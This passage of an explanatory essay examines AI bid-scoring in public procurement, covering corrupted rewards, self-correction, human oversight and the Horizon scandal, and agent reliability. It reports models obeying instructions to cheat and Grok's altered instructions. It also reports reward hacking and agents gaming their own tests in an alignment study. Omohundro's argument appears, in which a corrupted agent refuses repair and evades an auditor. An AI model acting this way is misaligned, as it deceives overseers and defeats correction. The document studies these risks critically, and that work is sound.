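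The record helps only if someone the operator doesn't control keeps a copy and is allowed to read it. The Albanian government has promised that Diella's decisions will be auditable, but has not yet fully explained how it will oversee tenders. Tirana Times reports that some of AKSHI's procurement procedures are state secrets, which would prevent most of the people who might complain from reading even a perfect log.

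### Asking a machine to cheat

An official who wants to rig a tender may also find it easier to ask a machine than a colleague. Nils Köbis and colleagues tested this idea in 13 studies with more than 8,000 participants, published in *Nature* in 2025 as *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*. In the main task, people saw a die roll, reported the result, and earned more for higher numbers. Someone who always claimed a six would earn about 70 per cent more than an honest reporter, whose rolls would average 3.5 over time.

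Some participants reported the rolls themselves. Others had a machine report for them, and the researchers gave them one of three ways to instruct it. One group wrote explicit rules, such as what to report when the die shows a two. Another chose which earlier participants' reports the machine should learn from, knowing that some of them had cheated. A third group only set a goal, on a scale from accuracy to profit.

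About 95 per cent of people were honest when they reported the die rolls themselves, and about 75 per cent when they wrote rules for a machine to follow. When they only had to set a goal, more than 84 per cent cheated. Someone who writes "if the die shows two, report six" can hardly miss that this is a lie, but someone who turns a dial towards profit can get the machine to misreport the rolls without spelling out the lie. The ministry's officials would likewise avoid spelling out their favouritism if they told a scorer to favour "dependable local partners" and left it to work out who those were.

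The researchers then studied how agents respond to instructions to cheat. Participants wrote instructions in ordinary language and gave them to either a person or a large language model. They did not consistently ask machines for more cheating than they asked of people. When the instructions called for outright cheating, fewer than half of the human agents complied, even though doing so could earn them money, while the models complied in a clear majority of cases. The same difference appeared in a second task, in which the agents reported income for tax.

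Telling the models in advance not to cheat made them less likely to obey requests to cheat, but usually didn't stop them entirely. A specific ban on misreporting in this task worked better than general reminders to behave ethically.

The sums were small, the participants were strangers on the internet, and the models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old. Newer ones may refuse more often. I still take the result seriously as a warning about procurement, because corrupt officials generally need help. A clerk who gets an improper order may refuse it, leak it or ask for a share, any of which makes the scheme riskier. If a model simply follows the order instead, the official avoids the risks that clerk would pose.

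### Whoever writes the instructions

A model's operator can also change how it treats everybody at once by editing its standing instructions, without retraining it. In 2025, changes to the instructions of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, altered its answers at least three times.

In February, users found that the instructions told Grok to ignore sources claiming that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. A senior xAI engineer said that an employee had added the line without approval, and the company removed it. In May, Grok began to bring up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. xAI said that somebody had changed the instructions without authorisation on 14 May, directing Grok to give a particular response on a political topic. The company promised to review such changes more strictly and began publishing the instructions.

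In the third episode, in July, Grok posted antisemitic messages and praised Hitler. This time xAI blamed a software update that had restored old instructions for about 16 hours, and said the language model itself was not at fault. The old instructions included one not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct.

Outsiders have only xAI's word for who made the changes and why. By the company's account, one employee was able to change what Grok told millions of people, and this happened twice within a few months, if one employee was responsible each time. A bidder outside the ministry who hides a line of white text in a document can't influence a scorer that widely, because the text affects only that document.

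The public noticed the changes in May and July because the answers were strange. A dishonest instruction to a bid scorer could be much harder to notice. In the road tender above, Firm A won by one point out of 100, so an instruction to add two points for "familiarity with local conditions" would have been enough to give Firm B the contract, and the written assessment would have read like any other. If the ministry published its instructions, as xAI began to do in May, Firm A could see that line and object. Firm A would also need a way to check that the ministry had actually used the published version.

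## Would a more intelligent system find and repair its own errors?

A more intelligent scorer might notice the two extra points for "familiarity with local conditions", work out that somebody added them to help Firm B, and refuse to award them. Some people expect the same with every kind of corruption. In steps, their argument is:

1. The more intelligent a system is, the fewer false beliefs it has.
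2. Corruption in a system shows up as false belief.
3. A system that discovers a false belief will correct it.
4. So a sufficiently intelligent system will find its own corruption and remove it.

If the three premises are true, slanted archives and planted phrases are a danger only to machines that are not yet clever enough.

Nick Bostrom makes the best case for trusting such a machine's judgement. Under his *principle of epistemic deference*, people should defer to a superintelligence, a mind far more capable than they are at almost every intellectual task. He applies this even to values. In *Superintelligence* he argues that our present ideas of what we want, or of what is morally right, are probably deeply flawed. He would let a superintelligence help choose its own values, because "it may see past the errors and confusions that cloud our thinking". He calls this *indirect normativity*.

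The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) that almost all sufficiently advanced systems will protect their goals from modification and their measures of success from corruption. In *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), he imagines an agent that loves books. If an arsonist gave it the goal of burning them, its future actions would destroy what it now values, so an agent that foresaw this would refuse the change. He allows a few exceptions, such as an agent that might give itself a taste for revenge to deter attackers.

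### When the evidence is false

Intelligence helps a system find beliefs that the evidence contradicts. If a clerk typed a price of 12 million as 1.2 million, a capable system could notice that the payments don't match. But it needs some sound evidence to compare with the error.

Suppose a system has to judge whether a finished road is sound from 50 inspection reports. Before it reads them, it puts the probability that the road is sound at 50 per cent. Honest inspectors are right nine times in ten, independently of each other, and there is a 1 per cent chance that the contractor forged the whole set. All 50 reports say the road is sound.

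A naive system would be almost certain that the road is sound. A perfect reasoner would account for the fact that 50 honest inspectors would hardly ever all agree (even for a sound road the chance is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5 per cent), and would put the probability of forgery at 80 per cent. But forged reports carry no information about the road, so it would give the road only a 60 per cent chance of being sound.

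A cleverer contractor would mix in a few unfavourable reports, so that the set looked like what honest inspectors would write about a sound road. The perfect reasoner would then be 99 per cent sure that the road is sound. Its reasoning contains no mistake. A more intelligent system with the same reports and assumptions would reach the same figure, so somebody has to go and look at the road to check whether it is sound.

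### When the objective is wrong

A decision can be corrupt without involving a factual error. Take the firm that lost because the committee's chairman disliked its owner. An extremely intelligent scorer could correctly identify the firm as good, the chairman as prejudiced and the award as illegal, yet still mark the bid as a loser if the scorer's objective rewarded agreement with the committee.

Once an agent's goal has been corrupted, its tendency to protect that goal works against repair. By Omohundro's reasoning, an agent that already wanted to burn books would protect that goal as carefully as the book-loving agent protects its own. Suppose somebody has changed a procurement agent's objective to maximizing the number of contracts Firm B wins. The agent expects to give Firm B 60 of the next 100 contracts. An auditor offers to restore the original objective, under which Firm B would get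 20. The repair would mean 40 fewer contracts for Firm B, so by its present objective the agent should refuse. Greater intelligence would make this forecast more accurate and help the agent evade the auditor.

This prediction concerns systems that plan ahead and can influence their own future. An ordinary bid scorer only returns scores, so it doesn't resist retraining. Omohundro bases the prediction on reasoning about ideal agents rather than on experiments.

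In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom wrote that a superintelligence could easily surpass people in moral thinking, to the extent that ethics is a matter of thinking, but that its designers would have to specify its original motivations. Indirect normativity is one way to do that. If a system's objective is to find out what people really want and act on it, then "people want Firm B to win" becomes a belief that evidence can show to be false. This is a good answer to the problem of a fixed objective, but it makes the system depend on its evidence about what people want, and that evidence can be corrupt too.

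### Rewards that cannot be trusted

Many agents get that evidence through *reinforcement learning*, in which a program learns by trial and error to raise a numerical reward. The reward comes from a person or another program, which makes reward hacking possible. Omohundro gives the example of a chess robot whose goal is to maximise its internal count of wins, which it can increase without playing. Researchers call this *wireheading*, after rats that refused food and kept pressing a button to stimulate the pleasure centres of their brains.

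Omohundro thought designers could avoid wireheading by defining the goal as what they want to happen in the world. Yampolskiy surveyed the proposed solutions in *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents* and concluded that the problem remains unsolved for self-improving systems above a certain level of ability. *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* considers four kinds of ideal agent, each with a "delusion box" that lets it alter what it observes. The box undermines the objectives of three of them. The exception is an agent that seeks only knowledge, presumably because it can learn nothing from a box it controls. This exception doesn't help the ministry, which wants an agent that builds roads.

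Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, put the general problem into mathematics. They call each situation the agent can be in a *state*, s. Every state has a true reward between 0 and 1, which measures what the designers want. The agent sees only an observed reward:

observed reward in s = Cₛ(true reward in s)

The *corruption function*, Cₛ, determines the reward an agent observes in each state. It leaves the true reward unchanged in an uncorrupted state but can change it to any other value in a corrupt one. In a boat-racing game, for example, an agent learned to circle in a lagoon and hit the same targets repeatedly, which gave it a high observed reward although it lost every race. Everitt and colleagues judge an agent by its *regret*, the true reward it misses compared with an agent that knows the truth from the start.

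Their first theorem shows that no agent can do well if corruption may take any form. Suppose an agent has to keep hiring contractor A or contractor B, and the true reward is 1 for sound roads and 0 for unsound ones. It tries both and observes a reward of 0 with A and 1 with B. In one possible world, these figures are correct. In another, A is good, B is bad, and corruption has reversed both figures. The agent sees the same thing in either world, so it has to follow the same strategy in both. Always hiring B earns the full reward in the first world but none in the second. Tossing a coin earns half the reward in each, on average, and no strategy can guarantee more.

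The general proof constructs the same kind of mirror world for any number of states. It replaces every true reward r with 1 − r and adjusts the corruption so that the agent observes the same rewards in both worlds. The agent's true rewards in the two worlds always add up to the same total, so any agent, however intelligent, has a worst-case regret at least half that of the worst possible agent.

An agent can do better if it knows something about the corruption. Suppose it knows that at most one of the two states is corrupt:

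| What the agent can observe | Reward information while hiring A | Reward information while hiring B | Truths that remain possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the contractor it is hiring | A = 0 | B = 1 | A = 0, B = 1; or both 0; or both 1 |
| Both contractors, whichever it is hiring | A = 0, B = 1 | A = 0, B = 1 | A = 0, B = 1 |

An agent that observes only its current contractor can rule out just one possibility, that A is good and B is bad, because this would require both states to be corrupt. Hiring B is then never worse than hiring A, but the agent doesn't know whether B is good. If it gets information about both contractors in both states, it knows that A is bad and B is good, because any other possibility would require both states to be corrupt.

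With more states, a limit on corruption may not be enough by itself. Everitt and colleagues construct cases with at most two corrupt states and many rewarding ones, in which even an agent that reasons perfectly about corruption does terribly. If 100 states might be corrupt, the agent can lose 99 per cent of the possible reward. It knows that some states are misleading but can't learn which, so it settles in the one that looks best, which may be corrupt.

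The remedy is to let the agent learn about a state without being in it. If at most q states are corrupt, the agent can learn every true reward as long as it can get reports on each state either from a state known to be uncorrupted or from more than 2q different states. In the second case, at most q of the reports are false, so the true ones outnumber them. Three reports on each state are enough if one state is corrupt, and 21 are enough if ten are.

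Some sources of information meet this condition better than others. People can evaluate situations carefully while the agent is back in a laboratory where nothing distorts the information it receives. Written stories also help, because an agent can read them in many places and they can describe almost any situation. Watching an expert helps less, because the expert's actions mostly reveal the value of nearby states. Everitt and colleagues expect agents that combine several sources to be the safest.

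The guarantee assumes that whether information is false depends on where the agent is when it receives it. If all the stories contain the same prejudice, a majority vote will confirm it. No agent can distinguish a world without corruption from one where every source is corrupt in the same way.

An agent without extra sources can still reduce the damage by choosing at random among high-scoring states instead of always taking the top one, a method called *quantilisation*. The agent is no more intelligent, but it is less likely to end up in a state whose score is falsely high. If at most 0.1 per cent of states are corrupt and good ones are plentiful, it loses at most about 6 per cent of the possible reward.

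### Asking a language model to check its work

Experiments on language models have tested a simpler ability, finding a mistake in an answer on a second look. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, had models solve school arithmetic problems, review their answers, and answer again, for two rounds. Nobody told the models whether they had been right. In a separate test of two models, the researchers used the correct answers to end the review as soon as a model got a problem right:

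| Model | First answer correct | After two reviews | Reviews that stop at a correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 75.9% | 74.7% | 84.3% |
| GPT-4 | 95.5% | 89.0% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 91.5% | 90.0% | not tested |
| Llama-2 | 62.0% | 36.5% | not tested |

All four models got worse without outside help, although GPT-4's score fell by only 13 questions out of 200. Scores in the last column could only rise or stay the same, because the models had no chance to change a correct answer to a wrong one.

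Suppose a model gets a share a of its answers right, then fixes a share f of its wrong answers and spoils a share b of its right ones:

new accuracy = a + (1 − a)f − ab

A model that is 95 per cent accurate gives 19 right answers for every wrong one. If it corrects half its wrong answers but changes more than 2.6 per cent of its right answers to wrong ones, its accuracy falls. The more accurate a system is, the more precisely it has to identify its wrong answers. Huang and colleagues concluded that the models they tested could not do this.

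Other researchers disagreed in *Large Language Models have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability* (2024). But *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) still described a "blind spot" in models' self-correction and looked for ways to remove it.

Meanwhile, developers had introduced *reasoning models*, which write out long workings before answering and often revise earlier steps. The 2023 figures therefore don't describe current systems. But these models learned to check their work with outside help. Developers train them largely by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can mark, such as mathematics and code, so a model earns more reward if it catches its own mistakes. That training can't directly teach a model to notice an unfair procurement criterion, because no program can mark the answer.

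The *Nature* experiment on guessing showed that newer models also still misjudge when they are likely to be wrong. Having a model answer repeatedly reduces random errors, but it does not reduce bias. Answering twice caught many errors in that experiment, and in 2023 Huang and colleagues raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 76.7 to 88.2 per cent by taking the most common of nine answers.

### Repairing faults that people have named

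AI agents can now repair some faults in a model's training as well as in its answers. In the Anthropic study *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 try to fix ten faults in smaller language models, including flattery, deception, invented facts, reward hacking and obedience to prompt injections. For each fault, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent repeatedly proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour, and received the model's scores on three to five tests of the fault.

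For all ten faults, the top-scoring method improved the model on another test the agents never saw. The best methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight human researchers proposed ideas for seven of the faults, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on each. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the humans couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts.

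In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 worked for about 60 hours to repair an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8, which scores slightly higher than Sonnet 5 on an index of general capability. The repaired model scored 65 per cent on an automated audit covering all ten faults, compared with 72 per cent for the version Anthropic released. So a model can repair a more capable one, at least when it has a good test to work towards.

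People had chosen the faults in advance, and the agents had a way to measure each one. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that without such tests the agents would have nothing to improve against. Methods that the agents developed against a single test did not generalise, so one test was not enough. The agents also cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged model, hoping to score higher by chance. The researchers caught and excluded these cases, but they warn that an agent that tried harder to avoid detection could manipulate the tests.

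*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that automated research on problems that are harder to measure could produce convincing work with systematic errors that neither people nor agents notice. Developers could then be confident in a system they had failed to fix, even if no agent was trying to sabotage the work. The paper doesn't test this argument experimentally, but Chen and colleagues likewise say that their results may not extend to research without reliable tests.

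### Errors that need an outside standard

As the ministry's scorer becomes more capable, it should make fewer mistakes in arithmetic and logic, misread fewer documents and notice more contradictions in the archive. Capability has helped less against deliberate attack. Superhuman Go programs still lost to the ring trick, and larger language models were about as easy to poison as smaller ones. A more capable scorer also can't detect that its objective is wrong if all its information agrees with that objective. It needs an outside standard for that, such as a procurement law that somebody enforces or an inspector the contractor doesn't pay.

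In some cases the ministry would have to create the standard itself. However intelligent the scorer is, its archive can't show how well the losing firms would have built their roads. If the law allowed it, the ministry could award some small contracts by lot among all qualified bidders and compare the finished roads with the scorer's predictions. Some of those roads would probably be worse than if the scorer had chosen the builders, but the ministry would learn whether the scorer had been rejecting good firms.

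## Do human overseers or second opinions catch the errors?

An outside standard only helps if somebody applies it, so many governments and companies ask a person to approve what a machine recommends, or have a second machine check the first. In Britain, auditors, lawyers, judges and juries all had a chance to catch one computer system's errors but failed to do so for years.

### The Post Office's accounts

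In 1999 the Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system from the computer company Fujitsu, in its branches. Programmers wrote Horizon's rules by hand, so it was not a learning system, and some of the code was faulty. In 2015, for example, a branch in Dalmellington, Scotland, recorded a delivery of £8,000 in cash, and Horizon entered it four times. The accounts showed £24,000 more cash than the branch had. The subpostmasters, self-employed people who ran most branches, were liable for such shortfalls.

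When the Post Office's auditors visited a branch, they counted the cash and compared it with Horizon's total. If that total was too high, even a perfect count would confirm a shortfall that wasn't real. Investigators and courts then relied on the same total.

According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), there were reportedly more than 900 convictions based on Horizon evidence between 1999 and 2015, compared with 90 convictions in the previous 11 years. The average rose from about eight a year to more than 50. This was a good reason to test the software before prosecuting anyone else, although it didn't prove that Horizon was at fault, because a better accounting system might have uncovered more real theft.

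According to Lloyd's *Post Office scandal*, around 1,000 people were wrongfully prosecuted. Some went to prison and some took their own lives. In December 2019 a High Court judge found that faults in Horizon could create false shortfalls, and that Fujitsu's staff could change branch accounts remotely. Parliament quashed the convictions in May 2024. *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals*, from the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, reports that over 14,000 claimants had received about £1.73 billion by 30 September 2026.

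### Presumed to be working

English law made Horizon's errors harder to expose. Until Parliament repealed it in 1999, section 69 of a 1984 Act required anyone who relied on computer evidence in a criminal trial to show that the computer was working properly. Criminal courts now presume that a computer worked correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary, as the government explains in *Use of computer evidence in court to be interrogated*. A defendant can challenge the presumption, but whoever runs the system usually holds the evidence of a fault.

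Restoring the old rule would also cause problems today because it could apply to every text message and email, according to the government's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings call for evidence*. The government would rather limit any reform to evidence generated by software, including AI.

Members of the House of Lords tried twice in early 2026 to change the law. An amendment in February would have restored section 69. A narrower one in March would have admitted computer evidence if nobody challenged it, if nobody reasonably could, or if the court was reasonably satisfied that it was reliable. Lord Arbuthnot, a long-standing campaigner for the subpostmasters, pointed out that criminal courts in France and Germany still function under stricter rules. Baroness Chakrabarti withdrew the March amendment because she expected the government to act through court rules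 instead, according to Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026). Baroness Kidron called this a "quick fix" and asked how defendants could make their case without proper access to the system, according to the same record.

The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee, which writes those rules, approved draft changes on 1 May for ministers to discuss with the peers. Its *1 May 2026 minutes* (2026) show that it had also discussed the "potentially severe consequences" of requiring proof in every case that the computer worked. Its *1 May 2026 agenda* describes the changes as encouraging compliance with existing conditions for admitting evidence, which is much less than ending the presumption. Even these changes are missing from *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026*, most of which took effect on 5 October. The presumption therefore remains in place.

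### Too much trust and too little

Courts are not alone in believing computers too readily. Psychologists call the habit of accepting a machine's wrong advice *automation bias*. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) measured it in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, in which 27 radiologists rated breast scans after seeing what they thought was an AI's rating. The researchers had made some of these ratings wrong on purpose. The table shows how often the radiologists gave the correct rating:

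| Radiologists' experience | AI's rating correct | AI's rating wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Least | 80% | 20% |
| Moderate | 81% | 25% |
| Most | 82% | 46% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists were wrong more than half the time when the advice was wrong. Training in AI may not be enough either. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a preprint by Qazi and colleagues (2025), 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken an AI course received a language model's advice while diagnosing written cases. Those whose advice included deliberate errors scored 73 per cent, compared with 85 per cent for those whose advice had none.

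People can also reject good advice after seeing a machine make a mistake, a tendency called *algorithm aversion*. In an experiment reported in *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), participants used information from business students' applications to predict how well the students had done, then chose whether to earn a bonus based on their own predictions or a statistical model's. Most people who hadn't seen the model's results chose the model. Most of those who had watched it make predictions, and therefore some errors, chose a person's predictions, even though the model was more accurate. In a later study, the same researchers found that people were more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its answers slightly.

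An overseer can't fix both problems just by becoming more or less suspicious. Suppose a scorer accepts or rejects 1,000 bids and gets 900 right. An official who approves everything leaves 100 mistakes. One who overrules 200 decisions at random corrects 20 mistakes but creates 180 new ones, so only 740 decisions are right. Overruling yes-or-no decisions improves the total only if more than half of them were wrong. Since the scorer is wrong one time in ten, the official has to pick cases more than five times as likely as average to be mistakes. The experts who overruled Meehl's formulas usually couldn't do that.

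### People and AI deciding together

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) gathered the evidence on such partnerships in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*. They analysed 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. The researchers measured differences in standard deviations, so that they could combine tests with different scoring systems:

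| Comparison | Average effect of combining |
|---|---|
| With people alone | +0.64 |
| With the better of the two alone | −0.23 |
| With the better, when that was people | +0.46 |
| With the better, when that was AI | −0.54 |

People usually did better with AI than without it, but on average the pair did worse than the stronger of the two alone. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent, and the two together 69 per cent. In another, on identifying birds, people scored 81 per cent and the AI 73 per cent, but together they reached 90 per cent. People who are better at a task may also be better at telling when the AI is wrong.

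People and AI working together did worse on decisions than the better of the two alone (−0.27). They did somewhat better at creating content such as text (+0.19), but that gain could be due to chance, and only about a tenth of the results concerned such tasks. Showing people the AI's explanation or its confidence made no reliable difference.

These averages don't settle whether a ministry should keep its officials. The ministry may not know in advance whether its officials or the AI will do better, and that can change when it starts buying solar parks. Also, in most of the experiments the person saw the AI's answer to every case and then decided, and very few divided the work between the two.

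*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh and colleagues, 2024) tested 50 doctors on written cases. Doctors with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76 per cent, and those with only their usual sources 74 per cent. GPT-4 scored 92 per cent when the researchers prompted it, so most of its advantage disappeared when doctors used it. However, the cases came with the facts already collected, so GPT-4 did not have to question or examine a patient.

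Two radiologists normally read every breast screening scan in Sweden. A trial of more than 105,000 women compared this with a system in which an AI estimated the risk in each scan and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist then read most scans, and two read those with the highest risk. Hernström and colleagues (2025) report that the AI system found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the usual system, with 44 per cent fewer readings. Some of the extra cancers might never have caused harm, so a more important measure was the number of cancers missed at screening that appeared before the next appointment. Results published in early 2026 put these at 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other, a difference that could be due to chance.

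The trial compared the new system with two radiologists, not with the AI alone, so it doesn't contradict the finding by Vaccaro and colleagues. But it shows that an AI can help when it directs human attention to the cases that need it most.

### What happens when the AI is switched off

An overseer who relies on a machine may gradually become worse at the task. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) looked for this effect at four Polish clinics. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The clinics introduced an AI that highlights possible growths, but still did some examinations without it.

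The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after AI was introduced. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients before the introduction and in 22.4 per cent of 648 patients after it. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. All 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies each.

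This was an observational study, so something other than the AI could explain the fall. Critics pointed out that the clinics became much busier. Examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, including 734 with AI, and hurried doctors may find fewer growths. Some critics also doubted that such experienced doctors could lose their skill within three months.

Another figure supports the critics. Even with the AI's help, the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3 per cent of patients, fewer than before they started using it. Since AI usually raises detection in randomised trials, this suggests that the patients or working conditions had also changed. The doctors might also have kept their skill but searched less carefully because they were used to being prompted. The study is a good reason to run a longer trial that measures skill directly, but it doesn't prove that AI made the doctors less skilled.

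### A second machine

A second AI doesn't get tired or lose practice, so the ministry might use one to check the first. How much this helps depends on whether they miss the same errors:

share of errors that get through = m × c

If the first checker misses a share m of errors and the second misses a share c of those, the share that gets past both is m × c. If each checker misses 10 per cent independently, 0.10 × 0.10 = 1 per cent of errors get through, or 10 in 1,000. If the second misses 60 per cent of the errors the first missed, 0.10 × 0.60 = 6 per cent get through, or 60 in 1,000.

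A less accurate second checker can therefore be more useful. If it misses 30 per cent of all errors, but independently of the first, then 0.10 × 0.30 = 3 per cent get past both. That is half as many as with the checker that misses only 10 per cent but tends to miss the same errors as the first.

Different language models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one widely used test set, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. If a question has four options, models that chose wrong answers at random would agree only a third of the time. Models from the same developer, or with the same underlying design, made more similar errors. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different developers. Buying the two best models may therefore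 provide less protection against errors than a buyer would expect from their scores.

This 60 per cent is how often two models agree when both are wrong, whereas c in the formula is how often the second model is wrong when the first is. It matters when the ministry has two models answer separately and sends any disagreement to an official. Two wrong models may disagree and reveal the problem if there are several possible answers, but they always agree if the only choice is to accept or reject a bid, so the official never sees the case.

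Models may make the same errors because a question is hard or has a wrong option that looks right, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure doesn't separate these causes from deeper similarities between models. The cause makes little difference to how many errors get through, but it affects the remedy. A differently trained model might catch errors that come from shared habits, but a tempting wrong answer could fool it too.

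*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) tested larger groups. All 37 models in the study failed the same 160 of more than 12,000 questions. If the models had chosen at random among each question's nine wrong options, the most popular one would have attracted about 23 per cent of them on average. On one question all 37 chose the same wrong answer, and on six others 36 of them did. But some of this agreement came from flaws in the test, so when many models agree on an answer that differs from the answer key, someone should check the key as well.

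### What a useful check requires

A checker needs information that doesn't come from the system under review. At the Post Office, a checker could have compared Horizon's total with bank records and the system's own error logs. At the ministry, officials could score a sample of bids before seeing the machine's scores, so that its answers don't influence theirs. This takes longer than approving a finished assessment, which is why organisations are tempted to skip it.

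Human approval becomes a formality when reviewers don't have enough time to check each decision. In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at the American health insurer Cigna had rejected over 300,000 claims in two months with the help of an automated system, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. No doctor, however skilled or conscientious, could read a medical file in that time. Cigna disputed the report's account of its process.

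A checker also needs the authority to overrule the machine. Subpostmasters were often the first to notice that Horizon's figures were wrong, and many phoned its helpline, but they couldn't make the Post Office accept their version. The people who could have stopped the prosecutions saw mainly Horizon's figures. Authority isn't enough, though, because the checker can also be wrong. For example, a remote worker wrongly told a Waymo that a school bus had no active signals.

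The legal scholar Ben Green examined 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He concluded that people mostly can't perform the oversight these policies require, and that the policies can make a faulty system look safe while shifting the blame to the person who signs off its decisions. He proposed requiring agencies to produce evidence that their oversight works before they rely on it.

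Regular drills can supply some of that evidence. Airport X-ray machines insert pictures of weapons into images of real luggage, which keeps screeners alert and records how many they miss. The ministry could do the same by planting 50 faulty assessments among the genuine ones each year. If its officials caught 30, it would know they were missing about 40 per cent of such errors. It could also give the same 50 to its second AI and count how many of the 20 missed by the officials the AI caught.

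## How reliable must a system be before it decides alone, and how is that shown?

Even if the ministry's officials miss 40 per cent of the scorer's errors, they are still useful because they catch the rest. Without them, the scorer's assessment would decide the award, and every error would take effect. The scorer therefore has to be more reliable to decide alone than to advise, and its average accuracy doesn't show whether it is reliable enough.

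### Equally accurate but not equally reliable

Suppose two AI systems each succeed at 60 per cent of their test tasks. The first always succeeds at the same 60 tasks out of 100 and always fails at the other 40. The second succeeds on three out of five tries at each task. The ministry could give the first system the tasks it can do and keep the rest for officials. With the second system, the ministry couldn't tell in advance which results would be wrong.

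Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measure this difference with a formula for consistency:

consistency = average over all tasks of (2p − 1)²

Here p is the share of repeated runs in which the agent succeeds at a task. For the first system p is always 1 or 0, so its consistency is 1. For the second p is always 0.6, so its consistency is only 0.04. (An agent that fails at everything also scores 1, so the figure means little without the accuracy beside it.)

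Consistency is one of four dimensions of reliability that they took from fields such as aviation and nuclear power:

- *consistency*: whether the agent does the same thing when it repeats a task;
- *robustness*: whether it still works when a tool fails or a user words the request differently;
- *predictability*: whether its confidence reveals when it is likely to fail;
- *safety*: how often it breaks a rule, and how much harm that does.

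Researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The oldest included GPT-4 Turbo, and the newest included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The models worked as agents on 165 general tasks, which involved browsing the web and handling files, and on 26 airline customer-service tasks. Each model attempted each task five times under the same conditions. The researchers then reworded the instructions, made some tools fail, and changed the format of the data.

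Accuracy rose steadily over the two years, but reliability improved only slightly overall, with moderate gains on the airline tasks and almost none on the general ones. Agents that could solve a task often failed when they tried it again. Most handled broken tools and changed formats well, but some did much worse when the same request was reworded. Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones, perhaps because they have more ways of tackling a task.

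Calibration improved noticeably, but a calibrated system may still fail to identify its own mistakes. Suppose a scorer is right about 900 of 1,000 bids, and the ministry lets it decide the 700 it is most confident about. If its confidence is a good guide, perhaps seven of those decisions will be wrong, and the 300 bids left to officials will contain the other 93 errors. If its confidence is unrelated to whether it is right, about 70 of its decisions will be wrong. Most models were close to the second case on the airline tasks. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 had even a modest ability to identify their failures.

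Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability needs to be measured separately from accuracy. An agent that always succeeds is also perfectly consistent, but current agents are far from perfect accuracy on realistic tasks. Their evidence covers only two sets of tasks, with one set-up for each, and the overall score depends on how they weighted its parts. It is good evidence that accuracy can rise without much gain in reliability, but the size of the gap could differ in other kinds of work.

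### A hundred steps

An inconsistent agent does worse on long jobs, because it has more chances to fail. Suppose an agent that runs a whole tender takes 100 steps, gets each one right 99 per cent of the time, and spoils the tender if it gets any step wrong. Its chance of finishing correctly is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

so it would spoil 63 tenders in every 100. To finish 99 tenders out of 100, it could afford only about one mistake in 10,000 steps.

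The calculation assumes that mistakes are independent and that nobody repairs them. If the agent notices and repairs half of its mistakes, it finishes 61 per cent of tenders correctly, and if it repairs nine in ten, it finishes 90 per cent. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, by the research organisation METR, attributes AI models' progress on longer tasks mainly to their being more reliable and better at adapting to mistakes. An agent's success on long jobs therefore depends on how often it repairs its mistakes as well as how often it makes them, and a test of single steps measures only its error rate.

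### What a clean record can prove

Suppose the ministry tries the scorer on a number of randomly chosen bids and finds no errors. If the true failure rate is F, the chance of getting through n independent trials without a failure is (1 − F)ⁿ. Statisticians usually ask for 95 per cent confidence, which means ruling out any failure rate that would produce such a clean record less than 5 per cent of the time. Setting (1 − F)ⁿ to 0.05 gives

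n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − F) ≈ 3/F

A run of n trials without a failure supports a failure rate below about 3/n. To show that the scorer fails less than once in 1,000 bids, the ministry needs about 3,000 trials without a failure. If one trial fails, the ministry needs about 4,700 trials in all.

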